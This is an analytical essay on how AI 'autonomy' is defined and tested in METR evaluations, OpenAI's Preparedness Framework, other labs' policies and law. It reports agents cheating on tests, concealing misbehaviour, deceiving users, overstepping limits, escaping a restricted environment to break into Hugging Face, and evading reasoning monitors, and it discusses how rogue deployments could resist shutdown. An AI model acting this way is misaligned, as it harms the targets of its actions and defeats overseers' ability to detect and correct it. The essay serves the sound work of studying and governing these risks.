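A test has criterion validity if its scores predict the outcome it is meant to predict, as when entrance examination scores predict students' later grades. Nobody can check autonomy scores against catastrophes this way, because no AI agent has caused one. METR acknowledged in 2024 that it had not verified that its score matched the dangerous capabilities of different models. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) still listed a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities as a goal.

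Researchers can check scores against milder outcomes, and the results so far are not encouraging. In early 2025, the best models could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, yet METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. A prediction based on the benchmark would probably have got the direction of this effect wrong.

Surveying users is not obviously better. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research, which drew on a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

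The attack on Hugging Face allows a rare comparison between test results and a real incident. It began about two weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran about 5% of the agents involved. None of the three figures for the model's time horizon would have helped predict the attack. Its record of cheating was a much better warning, since the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to pass a test.

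METR had noticed that the model tended to cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but it was somewhat reassured, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch and report these tendencies, it would probably also catch more worrying ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. OpenAI then did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until eight days after the attack began. This doesn't refute METR's reasoning, because the agents showed little sign of seeking power for its own sake and most of them ran on a different model. But the incident suggests that records of how a model breaks rules can predict some incidents better than the length of the tasks it can finish, although a single incident is weak evidence.

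### Why ruling danger out needs less

These problems don't affect every conclusion equally. To rule danger out, an assessor has to show only that the model lacks something the danger requires. To rule it in, the assessor has to show that the model has everything the danger requires, and that nothing outside the test would stop it. Most of the five assumptions therefore come in two versions:

| Assumption | To rule danger out | To rule danger in |
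| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | A dangerous agent would have to pass these tasks | The tasks include everything the harm requires |
| Elicitation | The testers came close to the model's best | Any honest success is enough |
| Realism | The test is no harder than the world | The test is no easier than the world |
| Honest performance | The model did not hold back | The model did not cheat |
| Prediction | Low scores go with low risk | High scores go with harm |

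An agent that can't set up a web server with clear instructions, working tools and nobody trying to stop it is very unlikely to manage a lasting criminal operation on hostile machines. The test's artificial tidiness strengthens this conclusion, because the agent would face harder conditions outside. It also means that an agent that does set up the server may still fail outside the test, when a supplier cancels its account or a defender changes a password.

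Ruling danger out is harder in one respect, because it depends heavily on how well testers elicit the agent's abilities. But a wide margin between the agent's measured ability and a dangerous level can make up for imperfect elicitation. If an agent fails 90% of tasks that take a person five minutes, a better scaffold is unlikely to enable it to finish work that takes a person a month.

The coverage condition can also fail if an agent can get around a task that seemed essential, such as AISI's identity check. Even so, finding one requirement that an agent can't meet is generally much easier than listing every requirement and showing that the agent can meet each one.

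### After the one-hour floor

METR's 2024 protocol used this asymmetry. It set a one-hour threshold below which METR thought a substantial risk of catastrophe (over 0.1%) was unlikely. METR deliberately made the threshold very conservative, so many models above it could also be harmless.

Passing the floor therefore doesn't establish that an agent is dangerous. Carrying a safe out of a bank requires being able to lift five kilograms, but most people who can lift that much couldn't carry the safe, and few would try. Passing the floor only means that a low score can no longer be used to argue that the agent is safe. An agent with a score of two hours might still lack the stealth, money or inclination to do serious harm, none of which the score measures.

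Models probably first passed it around early 2025, when METR measured a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The date is approximate because METR's time horizons and the 2024 score are calculated differently. In the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the confidence interval for the time horizon started at five hours even under the harshest treatment of cheating.

Developers then lost an easy and fairly convincing argument, that a model below the floor was too weak to cause a catastrophe on its own, whatever it tended to do and however badly they guarded it. METR had wanted a continuous score partly so that developers could see how much room was left before a model reached the floor. A model at 15 minutes, for example, was two doublings below it. Nobody has defended a second threshold, so developers can't tell how much room is left for a model at five hours.

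Raising the floor would require an argument that agents able to complete two-hour or eight-hour tasks are still too weak. That argument depends on questions that METR left open in 2024 and that testing on longer tasks alone won't settle, such as how quickly society would respond to a rogue agent and what a population of hundreds of thousands of such agents would need to cause catastrophic harm.

METR often advised developers whose models reached a threshold of concern to pause and build better, more specific evaluations before spending heavily on protection against a danger that might not exist. It recognised that a company writing new tests after its model has reached the limit will be under intense pressure to write tests that make the model appear safe. METR therefore called for independent experts to examine the new tests, and for public scrutiny where possible. Without that review, a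 developer could fulfil its promise to act at the threshold merely by changing the tests.

### Goals that no task can supply

Self-direction creates a more basic problem for a task battery. A task normally consists of an instruction, a starting situation and a rule for scoring the result. The instruction supplies a goal, so an agent that pursues it is doing what someone asked. An agent told to choose its own goal is still following an instruction when it chooses one. If the tester gives no instruction, there is no result to score. It seems to follow that no battery, however large, can measure an agent's pursuit of goals that nobody gave it.

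Defenders of testing can reply that testers don't have to score an agent on the task they gave it. A zoologist can learn what an animal does when left alone by watching it for long enough and recording what happens, rather than by setting it a puzzle. Testers could likewise put an agent in an open-ended environment, with tools, resources and plenty of time, and record whatever it does that nobody requested. They could give it a loose assignment or none, and decide afterwards which actions the assignment explains.

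METR has moved some way in this direction. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes eight open-ended challenge tasks used for a risk assessment published in May 2026. The tasks ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also collected incidents from its evaluations, developers' public documents and private reports by the companies, and rated each incident for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deceptiveness covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

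Tests can detect some unrequested behaviour. METR gave little weight to benchmarks designed to measure propensities, or to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on what agents had done while doing other work. An agent that erases evidence during a programming job, for example, has done something that no instruction or scoring rule called for.

But most of these records concern agents with an assigned task, so they are mainly evidence of unrequested subgoals. An environment with no assigned task would be a better test of final goals, but language models learn from training what an assistant is supposed to do. An agent that finds a broken program on an otherwise empty computer may therefore repair it because users usually want that. Whether this counts as a goal that nobody gave the agent depends on whether goals learned in training count as given.

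Observation, by contrast, can establish that an agent sometimes pursues unassigned goals, since one clear case is enough, but no number of uneventful runs can show that it never does. If an agent shows no such behaviour in n independent runs, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 uneventful runs, the rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million sessions. This bound assumes that the agent behaves the same way when it suspects that someone is recording it.

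The original argument is right that a set of test tasks can't score an agent for open-ended self-direction, because scoring requires someone to decide in advance what the agent should aim at. But it is wrong to rule out evidence of self-direction. Recorded behaviour can still reveal it, and can justify precautions before anyone has found a way to measure it.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR collected those incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which largely abandons the attempt to infer risk from a single score. METR asked whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It also asked how well such a deployment could withstand the companies' attempts to find it and shut it down.

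Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how its staff used and supervised them. METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

To assess the agents' means, METR drew on six benchmarks, the open-ended tasks and the companies' accounts of how they use agents. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Agents were much weaker when a challenge required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. A time horizon based on software tasks would not show this difference, even though stealth is probably among the abilities that a rogue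 deployment needs most.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

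This conclusion is more useful than a time horizon because it is about a particular event and how far it could go. A rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity together, so even when the evidence on motive is poor, as it usually is, assessors can rule out the worst outcomes by showing that agents lack the means. The conclusion still depends on assumptions about elicitation and realism, but a mistake in one benchmark is less likely to decide the result.

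The July attack is broadly consistent with METR's judgement, though it isn't a clean test. OpenAI had started the agents, but nobody there knew they were working together against an outside target. The agents lost their access within days, but they rarely tried to hide from people, so the incident is little evidence of how long a more secretive group would have lasted.

The assessment depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, and could also remove non-public details. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, whereas OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

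In 2024, METR considered it essential that anyone could specify the result in advance and that the result depended as little as possible on the judgement of a small group, because the protocol was meant to suit public commitments. METR has also given up this requirement. "Plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity" is a small group's judgement. Another team might reasonably judge the same evidence differently, and a developer can't easily promise today to act when METR's opinion changes from "small" to "robust".

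METR seems to have accepted this drawback. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and has since listed on its website an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Like the May report, that assessment covers a company over a period of time, whereas the 2024 protocol tested one model at a time. Assessing a company suits risks that arise inside a developer, because the same model can be much more dangerous in a company that gives it broad access and rarely checks its work.

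## How the definition decides whether a safety threshold is crossed

A developer that promises to act at a threshold has to write down in advance what would cross it, whereas METR can weigh whatever evidence a company gives it and then state an opinion. If the threshold concerns autonomy, the developer has to specify at least one of the four senses of the term, and two reasonable wordings can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

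### One scale for several abilities

OpenAI (2023) made "model autonomy" one of four risks it tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The other three were cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI included autonomy because an autonomous model would let people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it, and because a model would need autonomy to copy itself outside the company, improve itself or acquire resources.

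| Level | What the model can do |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to |
| Medium | Reliably complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as by renting a cloud server or finishing a freelance job; *or* do well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial code base |
| High | Do new, open-ended machine-learning work in a real code base that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
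| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably in the outside world with minimal instruction; *or* copy itself out past current security; *or* do AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safety measures in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

The High and Critical levels measure different abilities. High depends on whether a system can complete tasks end to end in a single field. Critical can depend on self-sufficiency instead, so an agent that earned enough to cover its running costs and copied itself would be Critical even if it couldn't do the machine-learning work that defines High. A computer worm that makes money for criminals comes close to the first description of Critical, although OpenAI was clearly thinking of language models.

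The definition is cautious because a model can reach the top level, Critical, in any one of several ways. But two models might be rated Critical for entirely different reasons. Staff would know from the rating to stop development, but they would need to know how the model qualified before deciding whether to guard the weights, the payment accounts or the research computers.

### Splitting the category

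The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement became a "tracked category" with High and Critical thresholds. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became "research categories", for which OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests but set no such thresholds.

A tracked category has to meet five criteria:

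- *Plausible:* someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* the harm could mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new:* nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
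- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it after the event that causes it.

OpenAI's main explanation for the demotion was that the threat models for the two capabilities were not yet mature enough. It said that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. The second description fits long-range autonomy, because working alone for a week does no direct harm but could help a model that is trying to evade its monitors.

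A good argument for requiring measurability is that a company can always claim its model is below a threshold nobody knows how to test, and outsiders can't prove otherwise. OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly describes tracked categories as areas where the company has mature evaluations and continuing safeguards.

The objection is that a danger doesn't become smaller because the tests for it are poor. Under this criterion, the least understood capabilities get the weakest commitments, and a company that is slow to develop a test avoids the obligation that would come with it. The watchdog group the Midas Project later made a version of this objection, arguing that OpenAI could not prove a model lacked autonomy. But at the time of the change, even the detailed critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed the research categories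 under "noncentral stuff" and focused more on security.

The new definitions also changed what each capability covers. Long-range autonomy is the ability to perform, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to carry out a "High" threat, such as a cyberattack. This definition combines the ability to complete whole tasks with the ability to work unsupervised, and ties both to a harmful result. ARA covers surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, together with illegal acts that add up to severe harm. It applies whether someone instructed the model or it acted on its own initiative.

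OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is much narrower than Kinniment and colleagues' original, because the model must replicate and adapt without using capabilities that belong to a tracked category. Read literally, this excludes the Palisade agent that copied itself across four hacked machines, since hacking belongs to the tracked category of cybersecurity. The exclusion avoids counting the same danger twice, but a company could then report no ARA in a model that spreads by breaking into computers. A reader who knew only the older definition would misunderstand that report.

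Moving a capability between categories can change whether a company may release a model. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly released model at the High threshold for self-improvement, according to system card passages quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model meets that threshold if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model could probably do the machine-learning work that defined High autonomy in 2023, and the 2023 rules barred the release of any model that still scored High after safety measures. The 2025 rules list stronger security as the safeguard specific to High self-improvement.

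### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also had a level for autonomy, which it defined almost entirely as self-sufficiency. A model would reach the level if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. An agent that stole all its computing power would not meet this definition, even though it would be harder to control. The revised version of February 2025 had no separate autonomy level. It addressed loss of control by assessing a model's ability to reason about its situation and get around oversight, and it kept thresholds for automating AI research.

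Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, a model could reach the third safety level by showing "low-level autonomous capabilities", and testers were to look for early signs of replication. In October 2024, the company changed its formal thresholds to focus on AI research, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It kept general autonomy as a checkpoint for further investigation, based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

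All three companies began with a threshold for autonomy or replication and moved towards thresholds for automated research. One advantage of this change is that a company can compare a model's research with its own employees' work, whereas it can't safely release a model to see whether it can keep itself running. But a model that was mediocre at research and good at keeping itself running could have crossed the earlier thresholds and might not cross the later ones.

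### Three words in a table

The problem with leaving long-range autonomy without a threshold became clear in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the misalignment safeguards its own rules required, which are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides its abilities.

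The dispute was about one row of a table in the 2025 framework. Its middle column lists two risks from a model that is High in cybersecurity. One is that attackers could automate and multiply existing kinds of cyberattack. The other is that a model able to bypass OpenAI's restrictions could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The last column lists the required safeguards, including safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but doesn't mention long-range autonomy.

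Critics read the last column literally, as requiring the safeguards whenever a model was rated High. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, and would make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) said that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group.

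Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The table's wording supports the critics' reading, because the other safeguards in the column apply to every High model and nothing marks the misalignment safeguards as an exception. OpenAI's reading better fits the purpose of those safeguards, which is to address the second risk, and the company describes that risk as arising only with long-range autonomy. The framework's separate entry for long-range autonomy also gives OpenAI's reading some support. That entry includes a proposed misalignment report for models that are High or Critical in any tracked category, which would be partly redundant if every High cyber model needed these safeguards anyway.

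The same document allows an option between the two readings that neither side appears to have used. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments a company might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. OpenAI read the requirement as not applying, but it could have accepted that the requirement applied and tried to meet it by showing that the model wasn't autonomous enough to do the harm. It would then have had to present and defend its evidence in a safeguards report.

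### What the tests could show

OpenAI conceded that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies, such as TerminalBench, which tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line. Some other results in the system card suggest that the model has long-range autonomy, and others suggest that it doesn't.

The most striking evidence of autonomy came from Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. One scenario required controlling a remote computer through connections that kept failing, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed the model still making progress after tens of hours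 of analysis.

A pass on Cyber Range required only one success in 16 attempts, which makes it weaker evidence than it sounds, as with AISI's pass@10 scores. The networks also had no defenders who might interrupt an attack, and the model still failed the scenario that most directly required it to evade detection.

Some test results also gave positive evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Irregular, an outside security company, gave it multi-stage scenarios that tested planning, keeping to constraints and recovering from unexpected changes, and it solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the agent sometimes gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. This is poor end-to-end performance, but it is weak evidence about what the model can do, because anyone could add a line to the scaffold that restarts the agent whenever it stops.

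A larger problem is that the definitions overlap. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's example of what long-range autonomy makes possible is a cyberattack that no human directs. A model that can automate such operations therefore has most of what the definition of long-range autonomy requires. OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out this kind of automation in GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is hard to see how it could be confident that long-range autonomy was absent. OpenAI might answer that escaping a company takes longer and requires more deception than attacking a test network, which is plausible, but the definition doesn't make that distinction.

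### Who has to prove what

OpenAI used opposite standards of proof for the two capabilities. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it said it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the capability, and did not apply the misalignment safeguards. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to both, the model would have needed those safeguards even on OpenAI's reading of the table.

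The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that its new model lacked autonomy, given that the previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That standard is too strict, since no test can prove that a capability is absent. A company can instead assess whether a model is well below the dangerous level, but only after deciding what that level is.

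OpenAI's best defence is that it had other evidence about the danger. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months and thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But this monitoring examined the agents' work only after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not prevent harm in the way a proper safeguards report would require. Apollo Research, an outside tester, also found low rates of covert deception. However, its sabotage results were high enough that it warned against safety arguments relying mainly on inability, which include arguments from a lack of autonomy.

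The dispute had legal consequences because California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Violations can cost millions of dollars. According to Nolan, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own plan.

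The disputed table may not have been the text the law would enforce. OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under the Californian law. In that document, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond legal requirements. If that arrangement was already in place in February, the critics may have had a stronger case that OpenAI broke a promise than that it broke the law. A law that holds companies to their own commitments also gives them a reason to word those commitments vaguely, which makes disputes like this more likely.

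### After the July incident

The argument resumed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had reportedly worked independently for days. Nolan (2026) reported on 25 July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*, that Johnston said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now.

Johnston is probably right about the July models. They carried out a cyberattack that no person directed, which is close to OpenAI's own example. The framework defines the ability of "a model", and hundreds of agents carried out this attack together, but it should still count because an organisation that runs one model hundreds of times has to deal with what the copies can do as a group. The incident is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model that took no part, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI's judgement in February was wrong.

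The July case also depends on the definition of "deployment". The disputed safeguards are for "large-scale internal deployment", but the agents were taking a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now separates research, which includes testing, from internal deployment, in which employees use models for practical work. If the older framework meant the same by "deployment", OpenAI could say that these safeguards didn't cover a test, however autonomous the model was. That would be a poor outcome for a rule meant to contain misaligned models, because a model may be more dangerous during a test than at work. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for this test.

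The safeguards would probably have mattered. OpenAI later replayed the records of the incident through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is an easy test because OpenAI built the system knowing about the incident, but 30 hours would have been long enough to stop the run if someone had acted on the alert.

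Several critics argued that the July models had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can cross it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Calvin and Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, thought the incident looked like the work of a Critical model. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but told Nolan that the phrase about severity left room for dispute, because the threshold might require more serious flaws than those the agents used. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly.

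The 2023 version of this threshold required exploits "across all software projects", which hardly any attacker could achieve. The 2025 version requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical and described it as the first model to receive that rating, so it evidently did not count the models from July. Under the 2023 wording, Astra might well have stayed below Critical with the same abilities.

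OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also explains the threshold more loosely than OpenAI had written it, replacing "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step." A model that needs a person to approve its plan every hour meets the second description but not the first. The looser version is more cautious here because more models would cross the threshold.

### The rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI had noted in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it first published the framework well before models came near such levels.

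Three months later, OpenAI was still using the old categories. The passages that thezvi quotes from the November system card rate GPT-6.2 Astra in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, with the same High and Critical levels. But OpenAI said on 18 November that it now monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

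This makes the February dispute less important in practice. Anyone can check whether a deployment involves tools, but evaluators have to infer long-range autonomy from tests that OpenAI says it doesn't have. A rule based on tools will cover many harmless agents, and monitoring them costs money. But a company can't avoid the rule by arguing that its agent falls just short of an undefined level of independence.

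OpenAI has also proposed limits that don't depend on autonomy. In late 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI would base these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues, and on other evaluations. It wants the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

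Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is only distantly related to the risks an assessor worries about. A better scaffold could let an agent work for days longer without changing the perplexity of the model inside it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal replaces a relevant property that is hard to measure with a measurable one of doubtful relevance, though the emphasis on monitoring partly makes up for this.

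### Autonomy in the law

The European Union's AI Act uses the word "autonomy" for several purposes. It defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". A recital explains this as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention, so the definition is mainly about freedom from supervision. The definition was meant only to decide what the Act covers, and because it sets no minimum beyond "some", it can't distinguish a dangerous agent from a chatbot.

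Annex XIII of the EU AI Act is closer to a threshold. It lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The list includes the model's size, training data, training computation and number of users, as well as evaluations of its capabilities, including its adaptability, "its level of autonomy" and the tools it can access. The annex treats autonomy as a property of the model, not of the system as the Act's definition does. It doesn't define levels of autonomy, so the Commission could judge them by time horizon, a replication test or both. In practice autonomy seldom decides the matter, because the Act presumes that a model's potential impact is high enough once its training computation passes a fixed amount.

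California's SB 53 also mentions a "level of autonomy" when it defines an AI model, but its passage on catastrophic risk does not use the word. One risk it lists is a model engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adapts this wording, defining loss of control partly as "autonomous conduct" that would be one of those four crimes if a human had done it. OpenAI's phrase is less clear. If a criminal tells an agent to empty a bank account and then leaves it unsupervised, the theft fits the Californian wording. Whether it is also "autonomous conduct" depends on what autonomy means. Someone who takes it to mean self-direction would say that the criminal committed the theft and the agent was the tool.

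A definition based on conduct has a practical advantage over one based on ability. Investigators can establish what an agent did from logs, as they did after the Hugging Face attack, without having to estimate the most it could do. The disadvantage is that the evidence arrives after the harm. OpenAI's document tries to combine the two approaches. The definition of the risk refers partly to conduct, but the three tiers that grade it describe abilities:

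| Tier | Task ability | Ability to escape oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works autonomously for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

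Each tier combines task ability with stealth, so the "in conjunction with" problem could return. A model that outperforms human experts but can't hide anything from its monitors doesn't fit any tier neatly, and neither does one that programs only modestly well but hides its actions extremely well. OpenAI says the tiers are exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement. According to thezvi, the GPT-6.2 system card reports that Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests, so the way the tiers combine ability and stealth may soon need clarifying.

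The Hugging Face attack fits the conduct half of the definition better than the tiers. The agents escaped their developer's controls, which the definition covers separately from the four crimes. But they rarely tried to hide from people, so the attack is poor evidence for the stealth that tier 2 requires. It also fell far short of the scale OpenAI uses for systemic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A company could therefore truthfully report both that its agents had evaded its control and that no systemic harm had occurred.

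### Verdicts on four systems

The table applies the four senses to a computer worm, the agent that rewrites billing software overnight, an agent running Andon Labs' simulated vending business, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

| System | Freedom from supervision | End-to-end task ability | Self-sufficiency | Self-direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer worm | Yes | Almost none | Yes, while unprotected machines last | No |
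| Overnight coding agent | Yes, until morning | Depends on whether the software works | No | No, if every step serves the request |
| Shop-running agent | Yes, within the simulation | Considerable, but it earns far less than a good human strategy | No, Andon Labs pays for the model and computer | Unrequested subgoals, such as giving a supplier false prices |
| Hugging Face agents | Yes, for days | High in hacking | No, they ran on OpenAI's computers | Unrequested subgoals; final goals uncertain |

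Each of the four systems is autonomous in at least one sense, but none is autonomous in every sense. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as freedom from supervision, so they would rate the overnight agent very highly. METR's 2024 protocol focused on end-to-end task ability, so METR's judgment would depend on whether the billing software works. Kinniment and colleagues and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework focus on self-sufficiency, which the agent lacks because its owner pays the bills. Totschnig requires an agent to be able to revise its own goals, and would probably call none of the four fully autonomous. People using these definitions could agree about everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it was autonomous.

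Restating each claim without the word "autonomous" can reveal such disagreements. "The Hugging Face agents were autonomous" could mean "nobody directed the attack", which OpenAI accepts, or "the agents had aims that nobody gave them", which is much harder to establish. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the models as bypassing safeguards "while pursuing assigned goals". This conflicts with the second meaning but not the first, so Johnston can accept the description and still insist that the agents had long-range autonomy.

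Some disagreements remain after the restatement because they are about facts, such as whether training left the Hugging Face agents with a lasting drive for high scores, or whether a shop-running agent could support itself. GPT-6 Astra's profit in its simulated year was about $41 a day, which might keep a small open model running, based on Air and colleagues' estimate of rents. Astra itself presumably costs much more to run, and real customers may be less obliging than simulated ones. People who disagree about whether such an agent could support itself need better figures, whichever definition they use.

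The February dispute was so hard to resolve partly because it contained both kinds of disagreement. Better tests could have helped to answer the factual question of whether GPT-5.3-Codex could have carried out a long attack without human direction. The disagreement over whether the table required safeguards for every High model was about what OpenAI had promised, so no experiment on the model could settle it. How much doubt should trigger the safeguards is a policy question, which OpenAI answered in opposite ways for hacking and for autonomy within a single system card.

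The last column of the table matters least to the companies' thresholds, though it attracts the most public argument. None of the autonomy and replication definitions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind requires a model to choose its own goals, and OpenAI's definition of ARA explicitly includes a model that is following instructions. Two of OpenAI's other research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, cover what a model tends to do, but they also don't specify whose goal it serves. So even if people who object to calling the Hugging Face agents "rogue" are right about the agents' motives, OpenAI would still have to decide whether the models had crossed a threshold.
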